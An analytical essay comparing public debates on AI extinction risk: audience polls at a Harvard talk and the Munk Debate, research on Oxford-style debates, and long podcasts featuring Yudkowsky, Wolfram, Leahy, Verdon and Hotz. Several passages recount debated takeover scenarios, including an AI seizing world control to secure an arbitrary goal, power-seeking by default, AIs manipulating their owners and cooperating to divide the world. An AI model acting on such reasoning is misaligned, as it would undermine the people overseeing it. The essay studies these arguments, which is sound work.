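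The audience answered the same questions on their phones before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that companies continued largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven probability ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. They also rated their confidence in that answer and how strongly they agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. Afterward, they reported how much they had known about the subject beforehand.

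About 180 people came to the event. Of these, 129 answered before it and 113 answered after. Kestin and Soares used only the 89 people whose answers they could match. This avoids a problem with the Munk result, where a change in who answered could be mistaken for a change of mind. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Matching also shows movement in both directions, as a third of the 89 raised their estimates, 7% lowered them and 61% kept them the same.

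| Knowledge of the subject beforehand | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject. The groups started with similar views, so the differences between them arose during the hour. The simplest explanation is that the arguments were new to the people who moved. The experts had presumably heard Soares's case before. Kestin and Soares suggest that some of Kestin's counterarguments may have meant more to the experts, but only two of the ten moved down, which is too few to show anything.

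Confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and it rose most among people who had known only a little. More people ended up undecided at Jane Street, where the audience heard two advocates, while more people felt sure at Harvard, where the audience heard one advocate and a questioner. The events were 15 years apart and differed in many other ways, but it would be unsurprising if hearing one case left people more confident than hearing two.

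The study has serious limits, and Kestin and Soares list most of them. People chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their average estimate before it began was about three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey, though that survey didn't ask people to assume that companies would go unimpeded. Some of the audience may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous vote. Kestin and Soares were also the two people on stage, and one of them was there to argue that the risk is very high. The averages are coarse too, because the answer ranges were wide and moving up one range in the middle of the scale counts as 20 points.

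Still, Munk could easily have copied the method. The Harvard figures can also be converted into something like a Munk vote by counting only the people who put the risk at 40% or more. Here they are with the two AI-risk debates that have confirmed before-and-after figures.

| Event | What the audience judged | Before | After | Winner under the swing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2011 | First movers in an intelligence explosion will quickly gain far more control than earlier pioneers | 45 for, 40 against | 32 for, 33 against | Against (Hanson) |
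| Munk Debate, 2023 | AI research and development poses an existential threat | 67% for, 33% against | 64% for, 36% against | Against (LeCun and Mitchell) |
| Harvard book talk, 2026 | Is the risk 40% or higher? | 57% yes | 65% yes | None, since it had no opposing sides |

The eight-point rise at Harvard comes to about seven people.

### What winners did in other debates

Two debates are too few to show what wins a vote on AI risk, but researchers have studied Oxford-style debates on other subjects. *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) uses transcripts of 108 Intelligence Squared debates from 2006 to 2015. Their format is close to Munk's, with seven-minute openings, about half an hour of discussion and two-minute closings.

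The study identified each side's talking points, the 20 words that most distinguished its opening statements from the other side's. It then measured how often each side used its own and its opponents' talking points during the discussion. Both sides used their own talking points less once the discussion began. The eventual winners cut back slightly more, although that difference could be chance (p = 0.08).

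A clearer difference involved words first used in the discussion. Zhang and colleagues counted such a word as a discussion point if one side introduced it and the other side used it at least twice, and they found about ten per debate. Winners took up more of their opponents' discussion points than losers did (p < 0.01). The researchers checked 50 discussion points by hand, and in 26 of the 33 clear cases the side that took up the point was attacking it. So the winners spent more of the discussion contesting what the other side had just said.

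One listener to the Jane Street debate similarly commented on *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* that Hanson often summarised Yudkowsky's last argument before explaining why he didn't find it compelling, while Yudkowsky seemed to reply without summarising. The listener found Hanson much more effective, but admitted to having been less sympathetic to Yudkowsky from the start. If debates about AI work like other debates, Bengio and Tegmark probably lost votes by not directly answering Mitchell's "dumb superintelligence" argument.

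The effect is modest, though. Using these patterns, Zhang and colleagues could pick the winner 63–65% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Counting laughter and applause was almost as good, at 60%. Counting the words each side spoke didn't help. Their method tracks single words, and the annotators found that in 13 of the 50 cases the word hadn't carried the same idea from one speaker to the other.

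*Winning on the Merits* (2017) modelled the strength of each side's topics, as well as its style, in 118 debates from the same series. The model could predict winners even for debates on new issues. That is some evidence that audiences respond to what speakers argue and not only to how they sound, although "strength" here means the power to persuade an audience, which a false argument can also have. The paper also notes that these debates have more structure, and more educated speakers and audiences, than most public debates. The same is true of the Munk Debate, so the findings probably apply better to it than to a four-hour podcast.

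### Persuasion, truth and cruxes

An audience vote can show which pair of speakers persuaded more people in the room that evening, provided that the same people vote twice and the organisers publish who switched. The Munk vote met neither condition, so the fairest reading is a draw, even on persuasion.

The Harvard audience became more worried after an hour with Soares, while the Toronto audience became slightly less worried after an hour and a half with four scientists. Votes like these can't show who was right, because the size of the risk doesn't depend on who was on stage.

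A single yes-or-no vote also can't show whether the speakers found a crux. Suppose Bengio and LeCun had agreed on stage that their whole disagreement depended on whether LeCun's safety design would work. That would have been progress, but someone with no opinion about the design would have had no reason to change their vote. In Zhang and colleagues' data, winning teams also tended to get more laughter during the discussion, and a swing looks the same in the vote count whether a good joke helped it along or a decisive argument produced it.

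A no vote didn't distinguish LeCun's reasons from Mitchell's. The organisers could have also asked, before and after the debate, whether superhuman AI was likely within a few decades and whether people would be able to control it if it came. If fewer people expected it soon after the debate, that would have suggested Mitchell's argument had persuaded them, and if more people expected it to be controllable, that would have suggested LeCun's had.

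## What happened over several hours on Machine Learning Street Talk

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram talked on Machine Learning Street Talk for 4 hours and 18 minutes in November 2024, without a motion or a vote. According to the summary the show published with the recording, Yudkowsky argues that advanced AI threatens humanity's existence because alignment is hard and AI systems may develop their own goals. Wolfram accepts that there are risks but questions whether AI systems would necessarily pursue goals in the way Yudkowsky fears.

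### The first three hours

The published chapter list shows fairly well how the hours were spent, but it is only a rough guide because each title gives just the main subject of a stretch of talk, and either man could raise anything at any time.

| Starts at | Minutes | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 33 | What AI can optimise, limits on prediction, one species succeeding another, consciousness |
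| 0:33 | 21 | The moral value of human consciousness, ethics, digital immortality, brain emulation |
| 0:55 | 27 | AI persuasion, truth in mathematics and ethics, quantum mechanics |
| 1:21 | 23 | How an AI might perceive physical laws, limits on computation, what motivates an AI |
| 1:45 | 66 | Explaining AI by purpose or by mechanism, how machine learning builds its solutions, predictability and safety |
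| 2:50 | 29 | Specifying goals, human existential risk, goals that emerge unplanned |
| 3:20 | 53 | Optimisers that arise inside other optimisers, changing goals and extinction, comparisons with biology, expert estimates |
| 4:13 | 5 | Economics and the spread of the technology |

Two early chapters cover existential risk, one alongside the succession of species at 20 minutes and the other alongside digital immortality at 40 minutes, but each lasts less than four minutes. The next chapter with human existential risk in its title begins at 3:02:18, about 70% of the way through. For the next 71 minutes, the two men discussed goals and what those goals might lead an AI to do to people.

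*Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, a review by a LessWrong user who expects AI to kill everyone, describes the early detours. Yudkowsky would say something like "the universe runs on quarks" to make the point that physics doesn't depend on what people believe, and Wolfram would reply that quarks have different masses at different energy scales. When Yudkowsky said that AI would do bad things, Wolfram would ask what "bad" means.

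Some of the detours came close to the subject. In one, Wolfram argued that space is largely something people construct, and that even a mind like ours, sped up a million times, might not construct it. An AI might therefore have a physics that is alien to us but still valid, though he added that to us it would still look as if it obeyed our physics. The reviewer agreed with him about space and thought the obvious next step, which Wolfram didn't take, was to conclude that we can ask in our own terms whether the AI kills us. If it obeys our physics as we see it, its private physics makes no difference to the answer.

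Wolfram also returned several times to computational irreducibility, one of his best-known ideas, which holds that the only way to learn the outcome of many processes is to run them step by step. A commenter under the review complained that he kept raising it even though Yudkowsky's argument might not depend on it.

The longest chapter of the first two hours was about whether to explain an AI's behaviour by its purposes or by its mechanism. People can explain a chess program's move by saying that it wants to win, or by tracing the arithmetic behind the move. Wolfram worried that words like "wanting" treat a machine as a person. He eventually settled on a more abstract description of a system as steering the world towards some outcomes and away from others. This let the two discuss where an AI would steer without first deciding whether it has desires.

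### Time until a crux

One rough way to compare long conversations is by how long they take to reach a crux, which here means a disagreement that has become the main subject and passes the three tests (a debater names it, the opponent accepts it, and the conclusion depends on it). Yudkowsky and Wolfram took about three hours, if their disagreement about goals and extinction passes.

Yudkowsky's four-hour interview with Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 gives a similar figure. In the notes to the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Patel advised listeners who wanted "the crux of the conversation" to listen from 2:35:00 to 3:43:54. He was using "crux" in its everyday sense, but he described that stretch as a debate about the main reasons he still thought doom unlikely, and such reasons are good candidates for cruxes in the strict sense too.

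In Toronto, by contrast, Melanie Mitchell's objection about "dumb superintelligence" passed the first test within half an hour but never passed the second, because none of her opponents addressed it directly. A motion can get speakers to state their beliefs quickly, but it doesn't ensure that anyone responds to them.

The MLST conversation was slow, as the measure suggests. But once extinction became the main subject, Yudkowsky and Wolfram still had 76 minutes, or 38 each, compared with about ten for each speaker in Toronto's open discussion. Even without its first three hours, the recording contains a longer discussion of the central question than the Munk audience heard.

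### The disagreement they reached

According to the reviewer's account, by the end Wolfram accepted that small accidental quirks in a machine-learning system could lead to unwanted behaviour later. He generalised from this that an AI will probably have at least one subgoal that nobody intended. He then asked whether an arbitrary goal in a very capable system is lethal on average.

Yudkowsky thinks survival and control are useful for almost any goal, and that people can get in the way of both. One example in the review sounds harmless: a system is told to copy a strawberry at the level of cells. A commenter pointed out that this task needs decades of advances in materials science, as well as equipment that doesn't yet exist. A war could interrupt the work, so a plan that first takes control of the world is more likely to succeed than one that leaves people to themselves.

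Wolfram had no such intuition. He seemed to think the set of all possible goals would be something like the set of all possible mollusc shells, each of which turns out to have some place in its environment. On that view, an unintended goal is usually just odd.

The disagreement easily meets the first test. Yudkowsky's whole case depends on the claim that an AI with the wrong goals would be lethal, and the two men spent much of the last hour discussing it.

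It passes the third test for Yudkowsky, because if most goals were harmless in a capable system, a failure of alignment need not be a catastrophe. For Wolfram the answer depends on whether he really thought that no point of view had priority, which the two never quite settled. If he did, proof that most goals are lethal would not have given him a reason to object to building such systems. The reviewer's impression was that Yudkowsky was frustrated because he couldn't get Wolfram to say that everyone dying would be bad and that they should work out, from a human point of view, whether it would happen. Wolfram may have been keeping his professional distance. But the early chapters on ethics and on one species succeeding another covered another possible crux, and Wolfram might have settled it in the first half hour by stating his view plainly.

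According to a commenter under the review, Wolfram said in his closing remarks that he "could be convinced" and that he now understood Yudkowsky's point better. In the reviewer's paraphrase, he also told Yudkowsky to firm up his back-of-envelope calculations, because they did not share an intuition. So Wolfram accepted that the disagreement was real and indicated what sort of thing would change his mind. The reviewer found this advice exasperating, since Yudkowsky had spent three hours trying to build that intuition.

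Yudkowsky and Wolfram had arrived at the same question but didn't agree on what would answer it. Yudkowsky offered arguments, while Wolfram wanted something closer to a calculation. A remark that MIRI (2025) quoted in its notice of the episode helps explain Yudkowsky's impatience. He objects to the phrase "AI risk" because "if there were an asteroid straight on course for Earth", nobody would call it asteroid risk. The comparison also helps explain what Wolfram felt was missing, since astronomers who warned of an asteroid could show people its orbit.

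This comes close to a double crux in Sabien's sense, but there is no sign that Yudkowsky said what would change his mind.

The four-hour conversation also left a question unanswered for listeners who already agreed with Yudkowsky. The reviewer expects disaster mainly because people are bad at building software to their own specifications, but suspects that Yudkowsky would expect it even if programmers made no mistakes. The reviewer wanted to know why, and still couldn't say after listening. Wolfram had mostly asked what goals are, and nobody on the recording was trying to answer the reviewer's question.

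### What listeners made of it

Listeners disagreed about when the conversation became worthwhile. Bill Benzon, on his blog New Savanna, called it long and rambling and found it hard to recommend in full, but thought the two did "find one another by the 4th hour". The LessWrong reviewer was "incredibly frustrated" for the first hour, then saw a "miracle" somewhere in the second, when Wolfram began to ask relevant questions. Another listener, who had spent about ten hours studying Wolfram's ideas, thought the problem was in the first two hours, when Wolfram paid little attention to the human perspective or to questions about what ought to happen.

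The chapter list fits Benzon's version best. The reviewer attributes the turn to Wolfram's idea about accidental quirks in machine learning, and the chapter on how machine learning assembles its solutions begins at 2:09:41, in the third hour. The idea may have come up briefly before then, or the reviewer may have misjudged the time, which would be easy to do in a recording this long.

Some commenters blamed Wolfram. One called him "deliberately obtuse" and recalled Yudkowsky telling him, roughly, that the forest was on fire while Wolfram wanted to define fire. Another said that Wolfram hadn't done the reading and so gave Yudkowsky no real opposition. The first commenter also criticized Yudkowsky, saying that he went on too long about contrived examples when he should have been checking whether Wolfram was following, and that his style doesn't persuade people who are new to his ideas.

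One listener who had watched the whole podcast defended Wolfram's questions as a way of learning. In this listener's view, Wolfram often noticed that he felt like agreeing but thought he had a duty as a scientist to pick the claim apart first, so his questions were a poor guide to what he believed.

According to the commenter who reported Wolfram's partial concession, a third group, accelerationists on Twitter, announced that Yudkowsky had been destroyed, though they clearly hadn't watched any of the conversation. Few people who come across an argument about a four-hour recording will check the recording.

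### Groundwork or homework

A professional interviewer of researchers and founders replied to the defence of Wolfram by saying that a scientist should prepare before spending four hours in public with a specialist. In the interviewer's experience, fifteen minutes is often enough. Wolfram could have answered many of his own questions by skimming the titles and abstracts of Yudkowsky's main writings or asking a chatbot for the highlights.

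The reviewer's main complaint about the first hour was that Wolfram kept raising objections Yudkowsky had answered at length in 2008. Benzon thought everything the two had to say about computation and AI risk would fit into a tight 2,000 words, which is about 13 minutes of speech at 150 words a minute, or 5% of the recording.

But reading would not have saved all of the remaining time. The reviewer found the conversation less frustrating in some ways than Yudkowsky's discussion a few years earlier with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who knew the rationalist community's ideas very well. Ngo seemed to think that people could safely train an AI to make predictions and then act on them, and the reviewer couldn't see how that differed from letting the AI act. Wolfram knew much less about the community's ideas, but he pursued the question of where strange goals come from. The reviewer wondered whether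 "maybe the rabbit holes were necessary".

The chapter list gives a rough idea of how much time preparation could have saved. The first 105 minutes, on consciousness, ethics, mathematical truth, quantum mechanics and the perception of physical laws, contain most of what it could have shortened. The next 66 minutes would have been harder to cut. During that time the two worked out how to talk about an AI's behaviour without arguing over "wanting", and how a training process could produce something nobody asked for. Wolfram then used both ideas to pose the question about arbitrary goals. Even if reading had saved all of the first 105 minutes, the pair would still have needed about 77 minutes to reach the chapter on human existential risk. A Munk Debate that started from the same point would have had only a quarter of an hour left by then.

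The listener who defended Wolfram thought that expecting people to read up beforehand would lead to fewer conversations. Wolfram is busy and has theories of his own, so he might have declined if he had been expected to prepare.

Many viewers also gain more from watching an intelligent person hear an argument for the first time than from listening to two specialists who skip the basics. One commenter under the review gave a 20% chance that Wolfram would publicly oppose ambitious AI research within 18 months and a 6% chance that he would grow more optimistic. The commenter said that watching Wolfram's face as he confronted unfamiliar arguments made the forecast easier, because it is hard to learn much about people who are repeating old thoughts.

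The same commenter noticed that near the end Wolfram said he couldn't do much processing of what they had discussed "in real time". Any change of mind would have to come in the following days or weeks, too late to show up in an audience vote at the end of the fourth hour.

### Leahy and Verdon

Nine months earlier, MLST had released a nearly three-hour debate between Connor Leahy and Guillaume Verdon, also known as Beff Jezos, whose movement, effective accelerationism (e/acc), calls for faster technological progress. Like Yudkowsky and Wolfram, they talked for hours with no motion or vote, but each came to defend a cause.

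The podcast version, *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*, is listed at three hours, including a few minutes of silence that Tim Scarfe accidentally left at the end. The debate starts at 3:35, and the concluding chapter begins at 2:41:46.

AI itself does not head a chapter until 1:02:29. Leahy and Verdon spent the hour before that on general principles:

- whether people should ban any technology (16 minutes)
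- leaded petrol, which governments did eventually ban (8 minutes)
- false vacuum collapse, a hypothetical process that would destroy the universe as it spread, and then dangerous aliens and tolerance for risk (about 10 minutes together)
- whether a civilisation should aim for growth or for something else of value (13 minutes)
- whether facts about the world can tell anyone what they ought to do (10 minutes)

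The order looks intended to get a concession first, as a lawyer might. If Verdon agreed that people should ban at least one technology, the argument could move on to which ones, and AI would be a candidate. After turning to AI, the pair discussed war, whether engineers should publish the designs of an F-16 fighter jet, and whether new technology helps attackers or defenders more. The longest chapter, at 36 minutes, was about institutions and regulation. "Existential Risks and Future Planning" lasted 9 minutes, just before the conclusion.

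Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who broadly shares Leahy's worries, took timestamped notes on the whole recording for *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*. He thought the discussion was good and reported that both participants did too. He found that he, Leahy and Verdon had remarkably similar pictures of how the world works, with a few differences that mattered a great deal for what to do. He wrote that Verdon asked Leahy excellent questions, many of which have no good answers.

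Mowshowitz's main complaint was that Verdon would make a reasonable claim, then a much stronger one that Mowshowitz thought false, and then go back to the first, sometimes several times. Both debaters often used the phrase "bait and switch". Mowshowitz described two Verdons. One talked about trade-offs, and Mowshowitz would have been happy to work with him. The other made sweeping claims, got carried away with physics metaphors, and spoke as if he were the first Verdon.

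This explains why the debate produced several clear disagreements but no stable crux. For example, Verdon admitted at least once that growth and the use of free energy were not his only ultimate values. That should have settled whether growth matters above everything else and let the two argue about how much it matters. But Mowshowitz noted that Verdon's position on related points kept switching, and an opponent can accept a disagreement as real only if it stays the same for long enough.

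The dispute about competition and regulation came closer to passing the three tests. Leahy held that society has to limit competition and ultimately enforce those limits by force. Verdon distrusted concentrated power and heavy legislation. Each man's conclusion about AI depends partly on this question, since anyone who thinks regulators do more harm than good has a reason to reject a ban even if the technology is dangerous. They discussed it for more than 40 minutes. But even if either had changed his mind about institutions, he might have kept his conclusion about AI for some other reason.

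Mowshowitz thought the first two hours focused far more on Verdon's views than on Leahy's, which he considered appropriate because most people already knew Leahy's position. The chapter on what Leahy would do starts at 1:43:34 and lasts seven minutes. Verdon later said Leahy was grandstanding. Mowshowitz conceded that some of Leahy's questions were a bit like traps but thought they had a clear purpose.

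A second reviewer was much less patient. *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate* is by someone who places themselves between the two camps. They think AI could become an existential threat but is nowhere near it yet, and they hoped to hear new and solid reasons for slowing down. Their notes for the end of the first hour open with "This is insufferable". By then the debaters had discussed petrol, aliens and the collapse of the universe, and the chapter on AI had just begun or was about to.

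The tone on the day was combative but not abusive. The two also gave a joint bonus interview, which appears in Machine Learning Street Talk's behind-the-scenes episode, *Connor Leahy*. The hostility soon returned on Twitter, where Verdon accused Leahy of calling for violence, based on Leahy's remarks about limits on competition. Mowshowitz checked the transcript and read the passage as an ordinary account of the social contract, in which people give up violence and the state enforces the agreement. He called the accusation nonsense and noted that Verdon had shown no real alarm at the time, though he also thought Leahy's phrasing was a tactical mistake.

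Several commenters under Mowshowitz's post worried more about the effect on everyone else than about who had won. One feared that AI safety supporters and accelerationists were sliding into a culture war, and another disliked Leahy's combative public persona and doubted it would help his cause.

### Length and the will to inquire

We can use the chapter lists to compare the three long conversations if we assume the main dispute begins at the section on existential risk or at the one Patel recommended.

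| Conversation | Length | Main dispute begins | Share of the recording already gone | Minutes spent on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Patel, 2023 | About 4 h | 2:35:00 | 65% | 69 |
| Leahy and Verdon, 2024 | About 3 h | 2:32:50 | 85% | 9 |
| Yudkowsky and Wolfram, 2024 | 4 h 18 min | 3:02:18 | 71% | 71 |

All three conversations took between two and a half and just over three hours to reach their main question. That may be a coincidence, and the figure for Leahy and Verdon depends heavily on what one counts as their main question. They reached the question of whether AI could destroy humanity nine minutes before the end, but they began discussing whether society should ever stop a technology within the first two minutes of the debate. The measure works best when speakers agree on what they are arguing about, which is a weakness because it would be most useful for diagnosing speakers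 who don't.

The two MLST debates still help to separate the effect of length from the effect of the speakers' attitude. Both appeared on the same podcast in the same year, and in both the host left most of the talking to the guests. If he had stopped each recording after 93 minutes, the length of the Munk Debate, Yudkowsky and Wolfram would have been discussing limits on computation. They needed another hour and a half to reach their main disagreement, and without it listeners would probably have concluded that they talked past each other. Leahy and Verdon would have lost their long discussion of regulation, but the pattern Mowshowitz described would already have been visible, because a debater can move between mild and strong claims as easily in the first hour as in the third.

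Length seems to have been necessary in Yudkowsky's conversation with Wolfram, but it wasn't enough in Leahy's with Verdon. The most likely reason is that Wolfram had less to lose, since he led no movement that would have felt betrayed if he told Yudkowsky he could be convinced. Verdon had followers who put the name of his movement in their profiles, and they might hear any concession he made on the podcast. Leahy was also there to win an argument, and people who expect a trap have good reason to answer vaguely.

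Two conversations can't prove this, and the speakers differed in more than their motives. Yudkowsky and Wolfram were discussing whether a danger exists, while Leahy and Verdon spent much of their time on what governments should do, where people's values are harder to separate from their predictions. Wolfram was also curious about quarks, consciousness and the foundations of mathematics, and for most of three hours these subjects took priority over Yudkowsky's argument.

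## One debater in two formats: George Hotz in August 2023

Hotz's two debates in August 2023, with Leahy on Machine Learning Street Talk and then with Yudkowsky on Patel's podcast, come closer to showing what happens when one person argues the same case twice. Verdon's and Wolfram's conversations on Machine Learning Street Talk couldn't show this, because they were different people with different things to lose. Hotz's debates were about equally long. Tim Scarfe told Hotz and Leahy that he would step in only if things got out of hand, and Patel said in his opening, as transcribed by Glasp, "I'll mostly stay out of the way".

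The comparison is still loose. Leahy and Yudkowsky both expect disaster by default, but Leahy wanted to discuss strategy and institutions, while Yudkowsky wanted to discuss what a superintelligence could do. Hotz had also just tried out his arguments on Leahy when he met Yudkowsky. And Scarfe asked for opening statements, which Patel didn't. Any of these could explain a difference between the debates. The similarities are easier to interpret, because they probably come from Hotz himself or from the loosely run 90-minute format.

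### Seventeen minutes of politics

Scarfe introduced Hotz and Leahy as if they were boxers. He announced a 90-minute debate with ten-minute openings and no live questions, to "maximize the carnage on the battlefield". The live version runs about 1 hour 33 minutes. A longer listing of the episode exists, but Scarfe was thanking the speakers by 1:29:32, so the extra time is presumably material added around the debate.

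Hotz began by agreeing with Leahy that humanity was in deep trouble, and Leahy replied, "Well, that was a short fight." Hotz expected machines to overtake people, because computers keep improving and people don't, but he thought he could live among superintelligences as long as he had one too. He feared a world in which a government or a few companies had one and he did not. He compared that world to a chicken farm, where one man rules many chickens because he is cleverer, and he did not want to be one of the chickens. He wanted everyone to have access to powerful AI, so that each person would have a machine on their side.

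Leahy agreed with most of this. He added the technical point that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so the machines would end up fighting or working with each other and ignoring people altogether. On the political side, he thinks of coordination as a technology that people can improve, and he was impressed by how well it already works. As an example, he described a video of a politician screaming in a colleague's face in parliament without anyone throwing a punch.

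Hotz and Leahy each used only about six of their ten minutes. Leahy offered to discuss either of Hotz's points, and Hotz chose the political one. They spent the next 17 minutes on it, about a fifth of the debate. Hotz argued that people keep the peace because modern states have terrified them into it, and that he would rather live in a world where individuals could supply their own food, water and power. Leahy asked why he didn't live in Somalia. Hotz compared himself to a tiger too weak to turn down the free meat at the zoo, and said he had a better chance of building a spaceship in America. They went on to discuss free time, Chinese building crews and aircraft carriers. At about 32 minutes somebody, apparently Scarfe, passed on a viewer's complaint that the conversation had wandered, and steered it back to AI safety.

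Hotz then asked Leahy whether he expected a "hard takeoff", which is roughly what Yudkowsky calls foom. Leahy said he didn't know but couldn't rule it out. He thought the likeliest route was somebody stumbling on an algorithm so efficient that existing computers would be enough, though he considered this unlikely. Hotz found a millionfold improvement implausible because software and hardware have tended to improve at similar speeds, and because new discoveries take years to turn into products. Leahy's case didn't depend on a hard takeoff, and they moved on after less than three minutes.

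### A disagreement with two minutes left

After that, the debate got more productive. At one point Leahy asked Hotz to build a language model that nobody could trick into breaking its rules, as a test of his claim that alignment is easy. Hotz replied that by alignment he meant an AI being on his side, and that whether someone else could exploit it was a separate matter. Leahy called this a good distinction, though he thought the line could be fuzzy. Clarifying what Hotz meant took about a minute and a half, whereas Russell and Mitchell never clarified what they meant by "intelligence" in a whole debate.

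Hotz also changed his position in public. At 1:19 he denied that powerful optimisers, meaning systems that are very good at reaching their goals, seek power by default. He thought people want power because evolution made them fight for it, and that AI would have a different history. Leahy answered that a chess program tries to turn its pawns into queens, although nobody gave it that goal, because a queen can do everything a pawn can and more. Three minutes later Hotz accepted the premise, and soon after he said he shouldn't have challenged it.

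He then moved to his main defence, that seeking power isn't the same as getting it. He said an AI a hundred times smarter than everyone else would win, but if the others were just as smart, they would keep blocking it. Leahy asked why Hotz's own AI wouldn't manipulate him. Hotz admitted that he couldn't stop it, and said he would treat it as a friend, promise it freedom and hope for the best. Leahy said he respected this as a consistent position, but that an AI wouldn't care how nice anyone was to it unless people had solved the hard technical problem of making it care.

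The disagreement they reached was over whether people can build an AI that cares about them, and it does fairly well on the three tests. Leahy named it and said he would be willing to talk about accelerating AI again if someone showed him how to build one, so it passes the third test for him. Hotz accepted that the disagreement was real, because he expected to dispute that such an AI was possible. It is less clear what settling the question would change for Hotz. If an AI could be made to care, a pause to learn how would make more sense, but he would still distrust whoever enforced the pause.

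There was too little time left to find out. At 1:27:44, Hotz said, "I don't know if we have time to talk about that today," and Scarfe closed the debate two minutes later.

Leahy had made this technical point in his opening statement, but Hotz had passed over it to talk about politics. The political talk was still of some use, because without the argument about states and fear, an answer Hotz gave late in the debate would have sounded like bravado. Leahy asked him to imagine a device that anyone could build in a kitchen and that would destroy the universe. Hotz said that preventing it would take an "unbelievable degree of tyranny", and that he'd rather die. So even if Leahy had convinced him that the danger was real, Hotz might still have opposed a worldwide ban.

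### The same question six times

Mowshowitz also took timestamped notes on the debate between Hotz and Yudkowsky. In his view, Hotz was effectively the opposing side and could raise any challenge he liked, while Yudkowsky defended a fixed position. Hotz brought up a protein-folding program, corporations as a kind of superintelligence, the total computing power of human brains, AIs that rewrite their own code, tiny robots made of diamond, and the physical limits on the brain's energy use. He also kept returning to timing.

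| Time | Hotz | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| 6:00 | Asked when superintelligence would come | The endpoint is much easier to predict than the date, though he expected human-level AI in our lifetime |
| 11:00 | Timing matters because it tells you when to shut AI down | Nobody will know exactly when it is about to arrive |
| 14:00 | Growth is mostly good, so the question is how fast is too fast | It depends what is growing; weapons, viruses and computer chips are the worry |
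| 40:00 | Treated the two of them as agreeing that foom wouldn't happen | He hadn't agreed to that; disaster doesn't need foom |
| 43:00 | Time would let people solve alignment | Progress won't be that slow, and the people working on it won't solve it |
| 1:29:00 | Said in closing that they had dismissed foom | He still disagreed, but it wasn't a crux |

Mowshowitz thought Hotz believed that people would be safe if he could refute any one step in the sequence of events Yudkowsky described. Yudkowsky kept answering that foom wasn't one of the steps. By the end, Hotz had repeatedly said that they agreed about foom, possibly five times by Mowshowitz's count.

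Listeners could easily lose track of what the two had agreed on. In *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a viewer complains that they passed over foom too quickly and that Yudkowsky was wrong to say they didn't disagree about it. But by Mowshowitz's account, Yudkowsky said that they did disagree and that it didn't matter. A debater who calls a point irrelevant can sound as if he is conceding it, and Hotz seems to have heard Yudkowsky that way too. Leahy had avoided this by saying how likely he thought foom was.

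Hotz had a better point than this makes it sound, but he combined two questions, how long it will be before superintelligence arrives and how fast an AI improves once it gets close. Foom is about the second. In his closing remarks, Hotz said he had come to argue against foom within ten years, which mixes the two. Yudkowsky was right that neither affects whether an unaligned superintelligence would be lethal. But he also wanted strict international control of AI chips, and Hotz observed that politicians would want to know whether the danger was one, ten or a thousand years away before acting. If it were a thousand years away, Yudkowsky's proposal would be hard to defend today. Arrival time was therefore a reasonable crux for what governments should do now, but the two never said which question they were debating, which a motion would have settled at the start.

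### "The whole crux"

At 1:24 Hotz said they had found the whole crux, which was whether superintelligences could cooperate with each other. He framed it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect, but each gains by defecting, whatever the other does. Hotz thought AIs would never escape this dilemma and would always fight each other. Yudkowsky thought sufficiently smart AIs would have every reason to find a way out and would be able to do so.

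Hotz had named the belief and Yudkowsky plainly disputed it, so it passes the first two tests. Three minutes later Patel in effect raised the third by asking why any of this would save humanity, even if Hotz was right. The answers in Mowshowitz's notes are the familiar ones that people have left some of nature standing and that AIs might like us enough to keep us around.

Neither answer depends on whether the AIs cooperate. Yudkowsky thought none of the AIs would want people to survive and flourish, and that could be true even if they were at war with each other. Although he described superintelligences as suns working together against human planets and their helpful AI moons, his point was that even one sun would outweigh any number of planets and moons. The viewer who wrote *Some thoughts* made the same objection, that AIs that fail to cooperate with each other aren't necessarily friendly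 to humans.

Cooperation was therefore a crux for Hotz at most, and not for Yudkowsky. If AIs could make binding deals, Hotz's balance of power would collapse, because the machines he counted on to hold each other back could agree to divide up the world. Foom had failed as a shared crux in the same way.

Hotz had already heard this objection in his debate with Leahy. About 54 minutes in, he asked whether a crowd of inconsistent AIs would all agree to wipe people out. Leahy answered that they wouldn't need to, because each could go about its own random business, and none of that business would include humans. The two then moved on to how many sovereign countries there are. Practice may have helped Hotz elsewhere in his second debate, but it didn't help him on this point.

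Patel's other important question came at about 1:19, after Hotz had suggested that a superintelligence would go after easier targets than people, such as Jupiter, and build a shell around the sun to collect its energy. Patel asked why it wouldn't come back for people afterwards. Hotz said that this would all be slow and was a problem for future generations. Yudkowsky objected that exponential growth doesn't leave that much time, and Mowshowitz was baffled that anyone would find Hotz's answer comforting. But that answer may explain more of Hotz's position than cooperation does. He had told Leahy that he was ready to die on the day he could no longer fend for himself. Someone who accepts the end of humanity as long as it comes late enough will care a great deal about timing, and will think Yudkowsky misses the point when he answers that timing doesn't matter.

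That could have been a crux, and it concerns values more than technology. Neither debate made it the main subject.

### What Hotz wrote the next day

In *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hotz (2023) named a different crux, though he warned that he was "totally" guessing. The crux was whether AIs will look more like formal systems, whose behaviour can be proved, or like inscrutable matrices of numbers. He thinks they will always be the second kind, and that this is good.

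The new crux, which underlies the old one, is whether AIs could cooperate with each other. Researchers at MIRI have shown that certain simple programs can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma if each can read the other's source code and prove what it will do. Hotz accepts that result but doubts that it applies to practical AIs, which couldn't prove such things about each other. He adds that the last thing he would do in a negotiation is hand over his source code. He is 99% confident that cooperation is impossible for complex systems with limited time.

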